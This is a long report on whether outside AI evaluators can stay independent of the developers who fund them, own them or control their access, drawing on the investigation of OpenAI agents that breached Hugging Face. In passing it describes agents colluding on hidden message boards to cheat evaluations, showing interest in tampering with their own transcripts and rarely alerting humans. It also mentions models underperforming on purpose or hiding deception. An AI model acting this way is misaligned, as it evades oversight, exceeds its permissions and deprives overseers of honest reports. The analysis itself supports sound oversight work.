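A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The dates support this, since the report came out on August 26 and Axios covered the appointment on September 9. But in Curi's account, the spokesperson did not say when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the position. Christiano was also a link between OpenAI and METR before the appointment, since he had worked at OpenAI and then run the organisation that METR grew out of.

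METR replied that it takes no funding from developers, which addresses the suspicion about money but not the conflicts that marriages and job changes create. Its policy covers conflicts of interest more generally and commits METR to reducing them where it can and disclosing the rest. In the accountants' terms, nothing public suggests that the marriage damaged the investigators' independence in fact, but a reasonable outsider could still doubt their independence in appearance.

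The two complaints also suggest opposite biases. Someone close to OpenAI might go easy on the company, while someone who already thinks AI is very dangerous might read too much menace into the agents' messages. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay that the Effective Altruism Forum republished, calls the incident "a major warning shot". OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot", so Cotra's use of it is poor evidence of bias either way.

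The critics have their own interests. The AI executives among them run companies whose products the evaluators would test, and the officials work for a White House that prefers to let the industry regulate itself.

METR's defenders point to the small size of the field. Few people outside the leading developers know how frontier models are trained, which is a good reason to hire from those developers but a weaker reason to assign any particular person to an investigation. METR and Redwood needed only three investigators, and larger teams in other professions routinely leave out anyone with a close family tie. But this team started work on the day it agreed terms and had little time to look for replacements.

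A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* made a stronger criticism, which would apply even if METR replaced every investigator who knows someone at OpenAI. The commenter praised the investigators' work but objected that their access to future incidents, and their free tokens, would depend entirely on "OpenAI's goodwill". OpenAI could demand restrictive terms and still take credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States.

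### How reporters used the word "independent"

On July 29 OpenAI called the work a "third-party assessment". By August 26 it was calling it an "independent investigation" in its blog post, and METR and Redwood had used the same words in their title. They described the work more modestly in their opening paragraph, as an "attempt to form an independent understanding" of what the models had done.

Most outlets called the investigation independent. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) described it as an "independent review", and Shivam (2026), in Business Standard, called it an "independent investigation" by METR. Fortune described METR and Redwood as "independent research firms", which could make two nonprofits sound like commercial companies. But it also reported that OpenAI had requested the analysis and set the dates, which helps readers judge independence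 more than the label does.

Axios described the outside investigation inconsistently. The headline *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) seems to credit everything to OpenAI, and the article introduced the two reports as "two new investigations". Yet one of the five discoveries, that hardly any agents had considered alerting a human, matches a finding in the outside investigators' report. Three days later, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) called METR and Redwood "two independent testing organizations" and mentioned that the investigators had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios published Curi's article about METR's ties 17 days after that.

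TIME's summaries of Perrigo (2026), *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, mentioned both a "new independent report" and the $400,000 in credits, the main financial tie to OpenAI. One summary said that the researchers had used the credits and "warn that could weaken the investigation". The investigators were warning about relying on AI, but a reader could take the summary's wording as a warning about accepting OpenAI's help.

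### What the investigation could establish

The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did on the message board between July 8 and July 13. The investigators tested whether their records were nearly complete, and they published findings that don't fit OpenAI's account. Their exact figures deserve less confidence because an AI model did most of the counting. For example, they reported that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

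The outside investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had handled the warnings in May and June properly, why training had produced agents that behaved this way, or whether the fixes would work. On these questions, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's word, including its most reassuring claim, that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

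The investigation doesn't fully meet the definition of independence used earlier. Wijk and colleagues were external investigators who showed a good deal of independent judgment and published unwelcome conclusions, but their terms didn't guarantee that independence. OpenAI could have removed much of the evidence for those conclusions, and nothing would have stopped it from choosing someone else next time. The investigation covered OpenAI's agents, so the report isn't an outside check on OpenAI itself.

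## Can evaluators be independent of those who fund, own or control them?

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in took no fee from OpenAI, but someone still paid their salaries. Evaluators get their money from donors, the developers they test, investors or taxpayers, all of whom can have an interest in the results. The table lists the bias to expect from each source and the usual protection against it.

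| Source of money | Likely bias | Usual safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Toward the donors' opinions, or companies they own shares in | Many donors, and a ban on company money | Donors can stop giving |
| Fees from the developer | Toward findings that win the next contract | Pay that doesn't depend on the result | The developer picks the evaluator |
| Free model credits | Toward keeping the credits | Disclosure | The developer can withdraw them |
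| Investment by a developer | Toward the investor and against its rivals | Shares without votes | The evaluator's owners still profit from pleasing the investor |
| Taxes | Toward government policy | Publication of results | Ministers control budgets and jobs |
| A pooled industry fund | Toward the industry as a whole | The fund picks the evaluator | Companies can stop contributing |

### Donations or fees?

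METR gets most of its money from donations and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, UK AISI and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It doesn't list how much each gave, so readers can't tell whether METR could afford to lose any one supporter. METR argues that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep the results accurate.

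Apollo Research asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it explains that it wants AI evaluation to grow into something like the larger, established testing industries, and that it thinks evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Apollo treats this as its approach for now and leaves open other payment arrangements.

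Apollo published four rules alongside its fees. It won't accept payment that depends on the outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, it won't take grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The second rule is probably the most useful. Without it, a developer could pay a flat fee for the evaluation and then reward a favorable report with a research grant. The rule on financial interests is weaker than METR's, which requires staff to sell their holdings in the kinds of companies METR tests. Apollo's version seems to allow someone with OpenAI shares to evaluate Anthropic, although bad news about Anthropic could benefit OpenAI. None of the four rules limits how much Apollo may earn from one client or how soon its staff may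 take a job with a client.

OpenAI's terms allow both arrangements, because assessors can accept or decline its pay and credits. OpenAI argues that outside assessment needs stable funding. Like Apollo, it rules out pay that depends on the results, but that prevents only the most obvious kind of conflict of interest.

There is still a fairly strong case for fees. An evaluator that works for free saves money for some of the world's richest companies, and philanthropists could spend their money on other things. Fees can also grow with the amount of testing. The case for donations is that a developer who pays for an evaluation can threaten the evaluator's income as well as its access, whereas METR risks losing only access.

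Evaluators who take no money from developers may still depend on them for access. The need for good relationships with developers, which affected the report on the Hugging Face break-in, also affected METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI for this assessment, but it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but METR listed these omissions among the effects of depending on the companies' cooperation.

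### What happens when clients pay their auditors

Companies have chosen and paid their financial auditors for generations, and the many studies of the results give mixed evidence on whether auditors favour management. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) overstates that evidence when it says that studies of financial auditing show a systematic bias in favour of management.

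*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company whose books they were checking had hired them. The others imagined working for a different company that did business with it. Auditors in the first group were on average 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules.

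The auditors in the experiment had no real clients to lose, so imagining whose side they were on seems to have been enough to change their judgment. This suggests that honesty alone may not protect evaluators from bias. But the auditors also faced no risk of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation if they were wrong, and those risks can make auditors more careful in real audits.

In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied audits of more than 1,100 American companies in financial trouble. They asked whether auditors who earned more from a client for other services were less likely to warn that it might fail. They found no significant link, and suggested that fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation outweighed the wish to please the client. AI evaluators probably have less to fear on both counts, because outsiders can rarely repeat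 a test on an unreleased model, so a mistake may never come to light.

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays evaluators comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired their own environmental auditors. About half the plants kept doing so. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to recheck a random sample of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

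Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The plants they inspected also cut their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Duflo and colleagues changed selection, payment and rechecking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Rechecking also works well for smoke because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. An AI evaluator's conclusion about whether a model might deceive its users is harder to recheck, and the second team would need the same access as the first. Still, the pressure that distorted such simple measurements probably affects AI evaluators too.

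### When a developer owns part of the tester

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also tests models. It publishes rankings of competing developers' models, and in February 2025 it announced that the US government's AI institute had approved it as an outside evaluator. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to Meta to lead its AI work but stayed on Scale's board.

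Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, and Scale said that it would remain independent. Scale might be right by a narrow legal test, because ISO/IEC's definition depends on control. But an outsider would have good reason to doubt a Scale ranking that placed a Meta model above its competitors. The press soon reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to take its business elsewhere. Google was reportedly concerned that Meta might learn its secrets, not that Scale would bias its rankings.

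A ban like Apollo's on investments from companies it evaluates would cover the conflict of interest created by Meta's investment in Scale. Pay rules and revenue limits would not, since an investment is not a fee. Meta and Scale did at least announce the deal promptly, so people who read a Scale ranking after June 2025 could find out who owned the company.

### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath?

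Readers had no such chance with FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced it in early November 2024 and kept most of the problems secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the work.

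For six weeks, readers took FrontierMath for a test with no connection to the companies whose models it tested. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about OpenAI's role either. In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

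OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, though Epoch held back a set. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the ones it had, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But people reading about o3's score in December would have wanted to know that the company reporting it had commissioned the test and could see most of the answers.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated. Its publication suggests that OpenAI's money hadn't stopped Epoch from reporting a result unfavorable to the company.

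Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the original work on FrontierMath for OpenAI and two further projects in 2026: an audit of the benchmark's data, and software for checking answers to open problems. It also lists evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch nearly always gives the sum for larger donations, and the grants from its biggest donor, Coefficient Giving, add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022. For company work, it gives only the subject and the year, so a reader can't calculate how much Epoch depends financially on OpenAI, the figure that would have mattered most in the FrontierMath case.

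Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that it will then have more money when its work matters most. The reasoning is sound, but it means Epoch gains financially if investors are optimistic about the technology it measures. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, so the conflict of interest is smaller than if Epoch held a stake in one developer.

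### Philanthropists with ties to a developer

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, also funds much of the outside work on AI safety. Its money has come mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In June 2026 the newsletter Inside the Black Box published *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which argues that evaluators' funding leads back to the industry they evaluate.

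The article's main example is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded what is now Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Another is SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects including its ratings method. Anthropic consistently ranks first in those ratings.

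The article says Coefficient has spent about $336 million on AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. It later gives the same sum as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. The second figure needs correcting because it is too low by a factor of about 20. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion.

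Even the first version is probably out of date. The article's figure for Coefficient's total funding of Redwood Research, about $25 million, omits a November 2025 grant of $36,566,000, which TNW reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That grant alone is more than a tenth of the $336 million.

The article also estimates that a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth could be worth $37.8 billion, which it describes as roughly seven times Coefficient's spending. That amount is more than 100 times $336 million and about five times $7 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $20.7 billion. Anthropic's valuation was still growing, so the higher figure may have been reasonable by June.

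These mistakes don't damage the central argument, and the missing grant makes Redwood look more dependent on Coefficient. Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The drop looks worse than it was, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full when it is promised. But an organisation with accounts like these would still find it hard to risk offending its largest donor.

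*Who Funds the Watchdogs* itself reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has directly influenced Coefficient's grants. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, which a captive organisation would be unlikely to do. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also argued that organisations like Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that governments move too slowly to build them.

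Berger is probably right about Redwood, but a grant can be both necessary and a source of bias. Tuna gave a better answer in an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), saying that more than $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025 came from other donors. Judging by Berger's comparison with the Gates Foundation, this was about a fifth of the total. More donors should make Coefficient less dependent on one couple. But Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for money from the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the new donors may be closer to the developers than the old ones are.

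METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees may not fully solve this, because it covers money that employees give or direct. The ban might not apply if an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund and the fund's managers chose METR on their own. METR accepts money from pooled funds. It also accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn is one of that fund's backers.

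TNW adds that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the need for checks grew. A smaller budget is plausible. Safety groups lost promised grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, although Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives reason to expect Anthropic donations to be different. It is less clear that the need for checks would grow, since a fall in AI shares might also slow the development of risky models.

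### Testers who answer to politicians

A government institute funded by taxes doesn't depend on developers or donors for money, but its staff work for politicians who have their own plans for AI. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported on November 8, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

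The story relied on two anonymous former officials. It fits an earlier report by The Information, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised on October 12. According to that report, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI.

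CAISSI was never independent of the government, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division". Critics fear that officials closer to the president could alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. President Trump has asked the leading AI companies to police themselves, so a damaging test result could embarrass the White House as well as the developer. CAISSI's staff also have reason to feel insecure, because the government fired one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

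No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why. Without the reports, outsiders can't compare what CAISSI says before and after the change.

The new arrangement could have advantages. Supporters told the Associated Press that CAISSI might gain prominence and perhaps money, and it needs both. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISSI more support. The company deserves some credit for asking for a stronger tester, though it may also prefer one national institute to many separate regulators.

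The UK AI Security Institute is in a better position, but it too is part of a government department. It has called itself "an independent evaluator", and it is financially independent of developers. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and say it publishes an unusually large amount about its methods and findings. It also found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and the malicious behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, neither of which was favourable to OpenAI.

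The institute's independence from ministers is harder to establish. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The institute has described a partnership with Google DeepMind as part of the government's work to speed up "safe and beneficial AI progress", so ministers may find a reassuring result more convenient than an alarming one.

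By the standards this report applies to private evaluators, UK AISI should disclose these ties and keep people with a personal interest out of the relevant tests. Its record of publishing unwelcome results is the best reason to trust it. British ministers could still pressure it as CAISI has been pressured, and the first sign outsiders noticed would probably be that it had stopped publishing.

### Are evaluators too close to the companies?

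An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* that evaluators are independent in name only. The adviser worries more about overlapping cultures, friendships and careers than about any individual. In the adviser's view, evaluators who share the developers' assumptions will test for the same things as the developers do. They will also want their reports to seem reasonable to friends at the companies, and may hope to work there one day.

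Evaluators and AI companies do overlap in staff and funding. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. A former Apollo employee went to Google DeepMind, and two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Open Philanthropy funded both Apollo and OpenAI. The critics of the August investigators made a similar complaint about METR, although some of them were AI executives and White House officials, who want very different policies from ControlAI's.

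One reader replied to the adviser that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street, because few other people understand finance. This reader wanted critics to identify bad decisions instead of inferring them from associations. Another reader argued that evaluators make regulation easier to pass, because lawmakers can require developers to work with organisations that already exist.

The comparison with financial regulators is a little too reassuring, since people also criticise those regulators for being too close to banks. Future jobs are probably a bigger problem than past ones, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company like OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient now. Evaluators who left years ago have experience that is hard to get elsewhere. Nobody in the exchange identified a test result that an evaluator had softened for the sake of a job.

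The adviser also complains that evaluators do developers' testing for free. This isn't true of Apollo, which charges its clients and is therefore open to the suspicion that it wants to please them. The adviser has an interest too, and suggests that funders of evaluations support ControlAI instead.

It is hard to write a rule against shared opinions. Disclosure and recusal can manage a financial conflict, because a shareholding is easy to identify. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and calls for research on when they sway evaluators. Until that research exists, the best protection is probably to have evaluators who disagree with one another about AI examine the same model.

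### How much can one client pay?

Financial conflicts have more practical remedies, starting with a limit on how much an evaluator earns from one client. If an evaluator has $20 million in annual revenue, all from fees, and $6 million of it comes from one developer, that developer's share is 30%.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid "material" dependence. They set no number for it, but point out that other fields typically use 10% or 15% of annual fees. For this evaluator, the limit would be $2 million or $3 million, and its contract is worth $6 million.

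To keep the whole contract, the evaluator would need total fees of $60 million under the 10% limit or $40 million under the 15% limit. It would have to raise its income from everyone else from $14 million to $54 million or $34 million, respectively. If its other income stayed the same, it would have to cut the contract to about $1.6 million or $2.5 million, respectively.

Few AI evaluators could manage this. One that worked only for frontier developers and charged each the same amount would need ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of customer. A 30% threshold would let the evaluator in the example keep its contract, but it wouldn't offer much protection, because losing the client would still cost the evaluator almost a third of its income.

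The result also depends on what counts as income. If $8 million of the evaluator's $20 million came from donations, the developer would be paying half of the evaluator's fees. A sensible limit would count free credits as well as fees. If the developer in the original example added $2 million in credits, it would be supplying $8 million of the evaluator's $22 million in resources, or 36%.

### Cooling-off periods, side services and registers

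Brundage and colleagues want people to go through a cooling-off period before moving from an auditor to a company it audits, or the other way. A long wait could exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models, so they suggest that recent employees of the company could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who hasn't recently worked there. The risk is that the lead auditor becomes a figurehead while the former employee does the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings might help, as it seems to have in financial auditing.

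Shares need separate rules, because someone can leave a developer and keep its stock. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Many frontier developers are private, and former employees often can't sell at short notice. An expert willing to give up the shares might therefore still be unable to lead the audit.

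A ban on side services would stop a firm from auditing a company that also buys its advice. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would keep firms like Irregular, which builds developers' test environments, from auditing the same developers. Audits would lose some useful knowledge as a result, since the firm that built a test often knows its flaws best.

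Public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes would be cheaper. If Epoch had put its OpenAI contract in one before it introduced FrontierMath, readers would have known about the money from the start. But the contract would have had to allow this, so a register works best when evaluators refuse to sign agreements that keep their funders secret. A register also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, as the Scale case shows.

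### Could developers pay into a common fund?

A pooled fund would go further by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

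Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several audits a year. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for letting developers choose their own auditors.

The plan resembles what worked in Gujarat, but the Indian plants answered to a regulator and couldn't leave the scheme. Developers could stop contributing to a voluntary fund, and its managers would know it. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which would give developers influence over its first rules and perhaps its first managers.

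Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They would have less reason to pay for tests of disasters that their policies exclude, or that would be too big for any insurer to cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Whichever one a country chose, the evaluator would still need the developer to give it access.

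## Can evaluators be independent when the company controls access and publication?

METR takes no money from AI developers, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. The developer also decides which version METR sees, for how long, and with how much background information. Under some agreements, the developer can change or block the report. Any of these choices can distort an evaluation, even if the developer doesn't pay the evaluator or mean to mislead anyone.

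### What can the developer control?

An evaluator can miss a danger (a false negative), or it can report one that doesn't exist or overstate a real one (a false positive). Each of the developer's choices can lead to either kind of mistake.

| What the developer decides | How the evaluator could miss a danger | How the evaluator could exaggerate one |
|---|---|---|
| Which version to share | Later training makes the model more capable or worse behaved | The developer fixes the fault before release |
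| How long to share it | The evaluator has no time to adapt its tests to the model | The evaluator can't repeat a surprising result that was a fluke |
| Whether to remove safeguards | A refusal looks like inability | Readers take a result from the unprotected model as a fact about the public product |
| Whether to show the model's reasoning | The model underperforms on purpose and nobody notices | An honest mistake looks like deception |
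| Which documents to share | The evaluator doesn't know about a tool that makes the model more dangerous | The evaluator doesn't know about a safeguard that would have stopped the attack |
| Whether to approve the report | The developer removes a bad finding | The developer removes context that made a finding less worrying |

The choice of version matters because models can change a great deal during training. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. MINT Research reports that in one scenario, an earlier version sided with the automated grader against its developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the earlier version would have badly underestimated how often the later one did this. The run had no safety training, and Apollo had trained the versions further for its experiment, so the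 figures don't describe the o3 that customers used.

Outsiders can't solve this by waiting to test the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may come from a company's internal use of a model long before release. These risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo expects that a tendency to deceive could appear partway through training and be hidden by the end, so it wants outsiders to examine the training run, including how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the work itself. But the Hugging Face case supports the argument, because OpenAI's agents had used hidden message boards in training for weeks before the attack.

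Outside evaluators often get little time with a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, 20 business days counts as enough for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up with results for a version that nobody will use.

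Evaluators need to test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and with safeguards to learn what the public can get from it. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that some hacking tests use lowered safeguards and don't measure how its public models ordinarily behave. That warning is fair, but results from tests without safeguards are still the right ones for judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

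Access to a developer's documents can change how an evaluator interprets a result. An evaluator that can read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can tell whether the model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed to refuse. Developers can instead give a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is better than no statement, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

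### What deeper access adds, and what it risks

Charnock and colleagues sort model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change everything inside the model.

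The probabilities are useful because rare behaviour is hard to find by asking questions. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities may be able to estimate the risk from far fewer attempts. With white-box access, evaluators can also alter the model's internal activity and bring out behaviour that no question would have triggered.

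Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels by the depth of an evaluator's access and the information the evaluator receives. They suggest the first, with black-box access and minimal information, for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. They suggest the second for a significant jump in ability, and the third for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The AI Assurance Levels, by contrast, describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

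Deeper access also gives an evaluator more to leak. Someone with the model's output probabilities could work out its size and some of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes staff time.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work through a controlled connection that keeps the model on the developer's computers, or read documents in a supervised room. Companies can log what evaluators open and give them accounts that expire. These measures are sensible and leave a developer less excuse for refusing access. But most of them also give the developer more control, since it runs the room and the connection and can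 see what the evaluator found interesting.

The paper came out in January 2026, before anyone noticed the open internet connections in Irregular's test environments. It is mainly about stolen secrets and deliberate misuse. Irregular's mistake was a different kind of security problem, and it gives developers another argument for keeping outside tests on their own premises.

### Who approves the report?

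An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to share what it found. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked developers which publication arrangements they had used. In the most restrictive option, the company reviews and publishes the report. In another, the evaluator publishes the report after the company has reviewed and possibly cut it. A company can also promise in advance to publish an independently written report without cuts. In the least restrictive option, evaluators can publish without approval once the model is released.

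The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 are near the restrictive end. OpenAI requires written approval and treats as confidential anything a supplier discovers with a model that is still unreleased on the planned date of publication. So if an evaluator found a danger so serious that OpenAI cancelled the release, the finding would stay confidential unless OpenAI permitted its disclosure. The same would apply to findings about a model that OpenAI kept for its own staff.

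Other excerpts are less restrictive. One exempts results that researchers obtain from the public version of a model and include in non-commercial publications. Most of its confidentiality duties also end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. Researchers therefore have more freedom to write about public models than about models the public cannot test.

OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular. Its review for factual accuracy can prevent false positives, because its staff may know why an odd result occurred. But a developer doesn't need a veto to offer corrections, and an evaluator that wants the facts right has good reason to accept them.

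### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR removed that veto from its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and is the most ambitious published attempt so far to assess several developers from the inside. METR used a six-step process to examine the AI agents that these companies were using internally between February 16 and March 16.

1. METR negotiated agreements with the companies, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy.
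2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.
3. METR ran its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.
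4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
6. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It then made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

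Because METR assessed companies instead of new models, it didn't have to fit its work into the last days before a launch. It could also consider monitoring and internal use. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. It also conceded that it hadn't designed the pilot to hold companies strongly accountable.

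The largest concession was that any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its private information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, those that remained would make the industry look safer than it was. The option could have influenced METR even if nobody used it, because METR knew that a company might leave if pressed too hard.

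Companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships.

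METR left out some unflattering claims, as described earlier, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That probably made it easier to recruit four rival companies, but it makes the report less useful. METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality, for example, and a customer or regulator would want to know whose was worst.

METR depends on the companies' goodwill, but it also has some bargaining power, because a company that visibly withdrew from a safety assessment would look bad. METR gave up much of that power by letting companies leave silently.

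METR deserves credit for explaining all this in the report's summary, where readers were likely to see it. In its later progress report for supporters, METR called the exercise "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, but didn't mention the silent exit or the redactions. The description may well be true, since there were few comparable assessments, but a supporter who read only the progress report would have thought METR had more freedom than it did.

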